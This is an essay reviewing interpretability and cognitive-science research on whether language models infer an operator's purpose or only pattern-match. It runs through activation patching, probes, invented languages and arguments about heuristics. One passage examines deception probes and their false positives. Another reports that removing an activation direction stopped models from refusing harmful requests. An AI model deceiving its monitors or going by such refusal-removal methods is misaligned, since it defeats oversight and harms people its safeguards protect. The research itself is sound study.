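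In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model outputs "coffee". A paired story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla goes first and pours tea. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied its activations at the last token before the answer from the second run into the first.

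| Layers patched | Answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| Any layer from 34 to 52 | Beer |
| Layers after 56 | Tea |

Tea is the expected answer if the patch carried over the finished answer. Beer is more surprising, because the model didn't give that answer in either of the original runs. Prakash and colleagues had predicted it from their theory that the model first finds where the answer is and then looks it up. In the story where Carla comes first, the middle layers contain a pointer to the first drink. When the researchers move this pointer into the other story, it points to beer, the first drink there. The lookup happens between layers 52 and 56, so patches after that carry the drink itself.

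The researchers tested each prediction on 80 cases that the model answered correctly. The patch after layer 56 produced the predicted answer in all 80, and the patch in the middle layers did so consistently.

A probe could have shown that the middle layers contain information about order, but not whether the model uses it. The patch shows that changing this information changes the answer in the specific way the researchers had predicted. In Bayesian terms, "beer" had a high probability under few rival explanations. One such explanation is that the patch disturbed the model and made it name the only other drink in the story. A patch from a story with different drinks but Carla still second would help to rule this out, because the pointer would then be correct and the answer should remain coffee.

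It is debatable whether this mechanism represents a belief. In the story above, Carla believes her container holds coffee because she put coffee in it, so a model could answer a question about her belief by finding the drink that goes with Carla and her container. It would need the same steps to answer "What did Carla pour?", which is not a question about belief. A model could track order and position to keep facts about several characters apart without representing that people can be mistaken.

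The researchers' second set of stories, which state whether one character can see the other's actions, comes closer to testing belief. If Carla can't see Bob and the model is asked what she believes his container holds, the correct answer under the prompt's instructions is "unknown". When the researchers patched in activations from a version where she could see him, the model named the drink instead. The model evidently keeps information about who can see whom and uses it to decide what a character knows. This is good evidence that the model represents beliefs, if that only means tracking what information a character has and answering accordingly. A stricter definition would also require the model to use the belief for other purposes, such as predicting what Carla will do.

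The experiments have other limits. They explain how the model reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does. The stories are short and follow a template, although the researchers also found the mechanism in another set of stories. The researchers caution that they are describing computations, not conscious reasoning. The question also named the belief to report, whereas an operator's assistant has to work out for itself that the operator's purpose matters.

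### Sarcasm, rehearsals and the word "morally"

Prompts that share a purpose usually share words and a tone too, so a probe can learn the words and tone instead of the purpose. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* with two existing probes for deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the probes text that looked deceptive but was not meant to fool anyone, such as an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's urgent surgery.

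Every text was honest by the researchers' definition, so each alarm was a false positive. Both probes raised alarms on 87% to 100% of the sarcastic remarks, deliberately wrong answers in a game, counterfactual statements and rehearsed lines. The rates were below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie, or spoke as a visiting alien. When the model played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, one probe raised an alarm 96% of the time and the other 4%, even though both were supposed to detect the same thing.

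Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes react to falsehood, role-play or deception as a topic, but they don't extend this conclusion to all deception probes. They averaged the scores over whole responses, while the original work left out the last few tokens of each statement for one of the probes. This difference may have affected the results.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They compare models to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To help tell these apart, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly skeptical, and putting models in similarly altered situations.

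Examples for a probe that detects an operator's purpose are easier to label, because the researcher writes the prompt and chooses the purpose, and doesn't need to know the model's motives. But if every prompt about delays contains the word "delay", the probe may detect only that word rather than the operator's purpose.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (November 2026) show how to check for this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They examined parts of 14 models that seemed to handle moral judgment. Researchers often find such parts with prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model completes with a word such as "justified" or "wrong". A part that affects the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the need to judge something, or just to the word "morally".

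To separate these, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases, and five annotators confirmed 227 of the pairs. Some pairs differed morally (comforting or mocking a crying child), some differed by another standard such as manners or prudence, and some only described better and worse things, such as a good or bad harvest. The researchers gave the models each phrase with and without "morally" at the end.

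The sparse autoencoder features that appeared to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on a phrase about a harvest ending in "is morally" as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between paired phrases, so the models may have had moral features that this method missed.

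The researchers also tested attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They patched one head at a time from the better phrase into the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, the ten heads that had seemed most tied to moral judgment still affected the answer without the word "morally", so they were not just reacting to it. But they contributed about as much to judgments of manners or prudence as to moral ones. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 with the word and 0.90 without it. Without the word, they contributed just as much when a phrase only described good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle.

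The models contained information about which standard applied. When asked, they ranked the right one of five standards highest for 81% to 92% of the prompts. A classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten heads 83% of the time, but it did equally well with ten random heads. In eight of the models, the researchers removed a direction associated with moral words. This weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% in most cases, and in seven of the eight it affected other judgments less. Moral content therefore seems to have a small effect of its own, much smaller than the classifier's accuracy would suggest.

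### Several explanations for one network

Even a patch with the predicted effect may not reveal which method a model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations.

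The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could perform the whole task on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each as a series of logical steps in 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate methods for performing the task and swapped activations, much as Prakash and colleagues did, to find where in the network each method might be carried out. Both methods had placements that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

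Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, and that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. For intent inference, this may be enough to establish whether information about the purpose affects the answer, since the explanations could all include that effect. Multiple explanations are harder to accept when researchers want to know how the model arrived at that information, because one might describe an inference and another a lookup of learned associations, and both could pass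 the same patching tests.

In November 2026, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for similar problems in small pretrained language models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", and the same method worked on most of the other two-step questions:

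| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where patching 12 random neurons changed it | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Of the changed answers, those that two separate subsets could each change | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Finding a group of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the information is only in that group. Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the data.

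In another experiment, which used questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced Qwen3-0.6B's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This does not show that the selected neurons held information about the capital, because the answers hardly changed when Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model needed them for something more general. Yavuz recommends this replacement test for all such experiments. The models were small, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the two-step results come from at most 11 questions per model.

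### A combined procedure

These methods fail in different ways, so a researcher can combine them to offset each one's weaknesses. A full test could start with an operator who bans a topic either to avoid blame for wrong advice, which includes the airline's worry about delays, or to protect a paid product. A free referral fits the first purpose but defeats the second.

1. **Name the rival heuristic.** For example, the model may withhold referrals whenever a prompt contains a ban and a word such as "sells" or "premium".
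2. **Train a probe on stated purposes.** The prompts should cover many operators and phrasings, and the fitting should include a penalty on large weights.
3. **Test the probe on unstated purposes.** These prompts give only clues, such as complaints about wrong guesses. Some should also contain misleading words, such as an airline that sells premium cabins but bans weather talk because of those complaints. The probe should do clearly better than a classifier that sees only the words.
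4. **Alter the represented purpose.** The researcher patches or steers along the probe's direction, so that activations that indicated the first purpose now indicate the second. Random directions, and patches from another operator with the first purpose, should have little effect.
5. **Measure behavior on held-out rules and unrelated tasks.** The held-out rules, such as "Do not discuss which seats are best", should play no part in fitting the probe or choosing the intervention.

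In the last step, the altered model should stop referring passengers to free forecasts and seat reviews, because an airline might sell either kind of information. It should still help them find a currency converter. The results would distinguish several possibilities.

| What the probe's direction carries | Free forecasts | Free seat reviews | Currency converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose that the model uses | Referral stops | Referral stops | No change |
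| A purpose that the model does not use | No change | No change | No change |
| A habit specific to weather rules | Referral stops | No change | No change |
| A general reluctance to refer people elsewhere | Referral stops | Referral stops | Referral stops |

The researcher should also make the reverse change, from protecting a product to avoiding blame. A patch that merely disrupts the model might well stop it from giving a referral, but is much less likely to make it give one it would otherwise have left out.

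A more demanding version would use the idea behind the "beer" result. The researcher could take activations from the run for a recipe service that bans sharing recipes because it sells them, and patch those activations into the airline's prompt. If they encode the general purpose of protecting a product, the airline's assistant should stop mentioning free forecasts. Neither original run would have produced that behavior, since the airline's assistant gave the referral and the recipe service's assistant was not dealing with forecasts.

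Gupta and colleagues recommend a 2024 study of refusals as an example of the check on unrelated tasks. The researchers found a direction in the activations that several models used to refuse harmful requests. Removing it stopped the refusals but barely changed scores on general tests, so the removal had not simply damaged the models.

A negative result from this procedure would be harder to interpret than a positive one. In Kwon's experiments, the probe predicted the sender's goal perfectly at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, but steering at that layer had no clear effect. Steering at layer 28 worked. A researcher who tried only layer 24 would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information. It is therefore best to choose the layer and steering strength on one set of operators, then run the final test on others.

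None of the studies above carried out all five steps for an operator's instruction. The procedure also requires access to a model's activations, which developers rarely give to customers of their commercial models. An airline using such a model can vary its prompts and compare the answers, but it would have to rely on the developer to examine the activations.

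## What "just pattern matching" can mean

After all of these tests, a skeptic can still say the model is "just pattern matching". People use the phrase to make at least five different claims, and only some of them conflict with intent inference.

| Claim | What would count against it | Does it conflict with intent inference? |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieves memorized text | Success on material that nobody had written when training ended | Yes, if the whole response comes from memory |
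| It relies on surface features | Responses that follow the meaning when familiar wording points elsewhere | Yes, for the responses it explains |
| It has many narrow rules and no unified model of the situation | One internal estimate that affects many kinds of response | Only if none of the rules uses an estimate of the purpose |
| Its developers trained it by statistical prediction | A different training record | No |
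| It lacks grounding or consciousness | Depends on the theory of grounding or consciousness | No, since intent inference requires neither |

### Memory and surface features

A model that only retrieved text would work like a look-up table, which pairs each stored input with an output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12. By contrast, one research team trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. On the full range of games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without that gap.

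Retrieval can also be approximate. A translation program that matched words by their pairs of letters could translate "kitty" as the French *chaton*, because "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". The program would handle a word it had never stored, but only because of the spelling. Calling it "just pattern matching" would then be a claim about its use of surface features rather than about what it had memorized.

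In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the content words of a text with random nonsense and asked models to translate the result into English. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing".

| Original | Altered text | Model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| He dragged a second chair | He dwushed a ghanc zawk | He dragged a spare chair |
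| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| seven years of relative mediocrity | phelse weashs of plulk scrowth | earlier seasons of steady growth |

The model needed the surrounding paragraph to work out the sentence about the chair, even though that paragraph was also mostly nonsense. The other two rows come from a sports article that the researchers tested on the day it appeared, so the model could not have memorized it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized an American football story about a player's contract, but it named the wrong teams and misread mediocrity as growth.

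In another example, someone asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about the safety of the flavor enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef, which was very close to the original question.

Memory is harder to rule out in their most extreme case. They replaced every content word in a passage about US federal law with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still identified the subject. The passage came from a published paper, and the model correctly filled one blank with "Massachusetts", so it may have remembered this text or a similar one. But it wrote about cigarette packages where the original had hearing aids, which a model copying the passage would not have done.

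The published results are mostly single examples, plus a rough automatic comparison of 150 longer passages. They are still good evidence that models do more than repeat stored text, but weaker evidence against reliance on surface features, because word order, endings and numbers are themselves surface features. But o3's use of one place name to reinterpret a whole paragraph about food seems hard to explain by surface features alone.

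Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. Using context to estimate what a garbled passage means resembles the first half of intent inference. But the experiment did not test the second half, because the translators had no operator's purpose to act on.

### Following the rules of an invented language

A model can also show that it is not just repeating familiar combinations by producing text that would be very improbable without its instructions. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the parrot idea, that a model's behavior can be explained entirely by which symbols tend to occur near each other. The title refers to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. For the test, they described invented languages to models without giving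 any examples of correct output.

One task used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed the prompt, both conditions should have produced similar numbers of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of output letter pairs that came from the list, over 50 stories per condition.

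| | No list | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3, without instruction training | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The last two rows use raw output; for the others, the researchers first removed extra text. Four of the five models clearly distinguished a list to use from a list to leave alone. Llama's results did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

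In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each verb. When the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs. But the models also put the required ending on fewer of the added verbs.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented languages. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it would give the wrong tense. All the models' outputs were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. This is weak evidence, because a model could beat random strings by copying symbols from the prompt. Exact translations are much better evidence, and Qwen3 with written reasoning produced some.

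The other translation task used mostly numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Zimmerman and colleagues think that models do worse when they can't express a familiar function in a familiar form. These models are old by current standards, so their low scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

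The successes count against the strong parrot claim, since the patterns of adjacent symbols in ordinary text would not lead a model to write a story full of "qw". But a model that only read the instructions literally could also have succeeded, because the prompts stated every rule in full and none of the rules had an unstated purpose.

### Many narrow rules

A third study suggests that some answers that look like the result of a calculation come from a combination of rough cues. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on a margin, calculated here with base-10 logarithms:

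margin = log(first number ÷ second number) + log(first unit ÷ second unit)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about 1.96 and the units contribute −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. The cues conflict because the first number is larger but its unit is smaller. For 3 km and 2 cm, the cues agree because the first quantity has both the larger number and the larger unit.

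The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. That alone would not prove that they used rough cues, since a model could convert the units correctly but imprecisely. The researchers therefore tried to use different kinds of information to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table shows the share of the variation each prediction explained when one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, compared metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

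| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| The same differences, in coarse steps of size | 84% | 75% |
| The exact size of both differences | 71% | 6% |
| Both quantities converted to a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| The margin | 69% | 2% |

The margin hardly varies among close comparisons, so it could not predict much there, but that does not explain why the simplest cues predicted so well. If the model were converting the units, which number looked bigger should not consistently bias its answers in one direction.

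The researchers also used a form of activation patching. When they replaced the parts of the activations that seemed to encode the number difference and the unit difference, the answer changed as predicted more often than when they replaced the parts that seemed to encode converted quantities. This is evidence that the model compares number with number and unit with unit. But the researchers calculated the predicted answer by adding the two differences exactly, which is also the correct method, so the result does not show that the comparison is crude. The best evidence for a heuristic is therefore the pattern of preferences in the table.

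Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism. They also studied models that answered immediately. A small reasoning model they examined often converted the units explicitly, but sometimes skipped this step when one quantity was obviously larger.

These results are compatible with the successes in invented languages. A model can follow unfamiliar written rules and still rely on rough cues to answer a quick question about length. An average score over both tasks would hide this difference.

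Evidence that a model has more than narrow rules has to come partly from inside it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe just because it could predict every position from a stored table. Under their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the situation. The description counts as learned only if it is harder to read from the raw input than from the activations.

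A system can even give accurate answers while having a badly wrong model of the situation. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned from taxi routes and predicted new ones well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

An assistant can infer intent without a complete model of a situation. Even with very little information about aviation, it could base its answers on an estimate that the airline is worried about delay predictions.

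### What training leaves open

Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next token. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly relates this to David Marr's levels of explanation, which separate the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs it. "Pattern matching" is a fair name for the problem but doesn't specify the procedure. Kelly compares the description to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

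A model could predict an airline employee's refusal to guess about a delay either by using common phrases from similar transcripts or by estimating what the airline wants from its staff. Either method would reduce its prediction errors, so knowing the training objective isn't enough to tell which one the model learned. Knowing the objective does help testers decide where to look for failures, because models tend to do worse on rare cases and unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks.

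Predicting ordinary text is also only part of a model's training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that instruction training and human feedback change what a model predicts, and that access to tools lets its predictions become actions. A claim about an airline's assistant should therefore cover the whole product, including its tools and system prompt.

### Grounding and consciousness

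Some people say a model is just matching patterns because it has never felt rain or missed a flight. Chen and colleagues treat this objection as two possible requirements for understanding. The first is the right kind of history, such as a use of "strawberry" that traces back to actual strawberries, and the second is subjective experience. A person can accept either, both or neither, whatever they think about the system's abilities and internal workings.

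Neither requirement settles how an instruction led to a response. An airline employee who has experienced rain might still refuse every weather question out of habit, without considering the airline's reasons for the instruction. A lack of experience could make a model's estimates worse, for instance if it misjudged what anxious passengers would take as a promise. Such errors would show in the model's answers, so testers could study them without a theory of consciousness.

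### Whether a heuristic can use representations

Researchers sometimes treat "it has a representation" and "it uses a heuristic" as rival explanations. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about that thing.
- The system can use the information.
- Using it makes the system's related behavior robust, meaning that small changes in conditions do not disrupt it.
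- The state helps cause the behavior.

BERT's shortcut of judging whether one sentence implies another by the words they share is hard to classify. The model presumably had internal states that tracked the overlap and affected its answers, but the third condition seems to hold only on ordinary test sets, not on sentences designed to make the shortcut fail. Yetman concludes that robustness depends on the task and environment, so a heuristic can count as representational in those where it works.

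This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a probe. The airline's literal reader needs representations of weather and time to apply the rule, but it still uses a heuristic. Finding rich representations in a model therefore rules out a look-up table, but not a sophisticated literal reader.

Definitions of "heuristic" also differ. Sasaki and colleagues use the word for a rule that relies on simple cues and gives a wrong answer for at least one input. If one wrong answer were enough to make something a heuristic, a model that carefully inferred operators' purposes but misjudged one airline would be using a heuristic too.

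### What the word "just" adds

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a "Redescription Fallacy", the argument that a system can't have some ability because a less abstract description, such as "next-token prediction" or "linear algebra", also fits the system. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that by the same reasoning, a model isn't even a next-token predictor, because it is just crunching numbers.

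*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, explained apparent reasoning as pattern completion, in which the prompt sets up a pattern and the model continues it. Readers took Shanahan to be dismissing the models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects that reading and says he would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, instead of "reduced to" it as in the earlier paper.

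"Just" can still be useful when it means that the simpler description predicts new cases as well as the richer one. For example, if an assistant declines exactly when a message contains "weather", that description predicts all its answers, and mentioning purposes adds nothing. But a simpler description can be true without predicting new cases as well as the richer one, so this claim has to be tested.

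People also rely on patterns more than they tend to think, so if using heuristics ruled out intelligence, it would rule out much of human intelligence too. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that adults who can correctly define an even number often mistake 798 for an odd one, and that people who agree that any three-sided polygon is a triangle leave out uneven triangles when picking out triangles.

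Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answers this in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He doesn't want a machine that forgets to "carry the one" in arithmetic just because humans sometimes do. An airline could reasonably agree, since it cares whether its assistant handles the next odd question, even if an employee might also have got it wrong. Human error weakens the argument that real intelligence doesn't rely on heuristics, but it doesn't show that a particular response came from an inferred purpose.

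The skeptics' best argument is that models' abilities are patchy and depend on familiarity. This argument does not rely on the word "just" or on how models are trained. An ability can disappear when the symbols change, when a familiar task has an unfamiliar twist, or when the same problem is framed differently. The quantity comparisons show how a few rough cues can produce good scores until the cues conflict. And because training data are so vast, test items that look new may have close relatives in them. On this view, testers should expect a good answer to an odd question to come from another shortcut.

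That is a good reason for caution about claims that cover untested cases, but it is much less convincing as an argument that models never do anything else. A failure on one translation task does not explain exact answers on another, and no one can test for an unknown shortcut until it is described specifically enough to predict something. The strongest skeptical claims are therefore about how widely models infer purposes. A model may do so for common kinds of rules and fall back on wording for rare ones.

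### Holding "it really understands" to the same standard

The opposite claim is just as loose. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION applies a formula that ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will favor LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about internal structure will favor EQUATION. More test items of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. Testing both programs on a time missing from LOOK-UP's table would at least show that they work differently.

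One recommendation is to specify the system, what it is supposed to understand and what would count as understanding, then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. A good explanation from the model is not enough to show understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of the written reasoning steps barely hurt performance.

For the airline's assistant, "it's just pattern matching" could mean that when an airline bans talk of current weather and its prompt only hints at the reason, the assistant follows the rule's wording when answering passengers' questions in English, whatever the hint suggests. The heuristic competing with intent inference here is reading the rule literally. The claim would be wrong if changing the hint from complaints about delay predictions to complaints about outdated temperatures reliably changed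 how the assistant answered "Will tonight's flight leave on time?", but only when the rule was in the prompt.

The claim "It really understands what operators want" could be made more specific: "When an operator bans a topic and only hints at the reason, this assistant gives free referrals that suit the ban's likely purpose and withholds those that defeat it." The rival heuristic is to withhold free alternatives to anything the business sells. The test could cover 20 invented businesses that the assistant has not seen before, with several wordings of each ban. Some of the businesses, like the free weather-guessing game, should have nothing to sell.

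Both claims could be true of the same assistant. It might follow the wording of the airline's weather rule and still work out why the owners of most of the other businesses would not want a referral.
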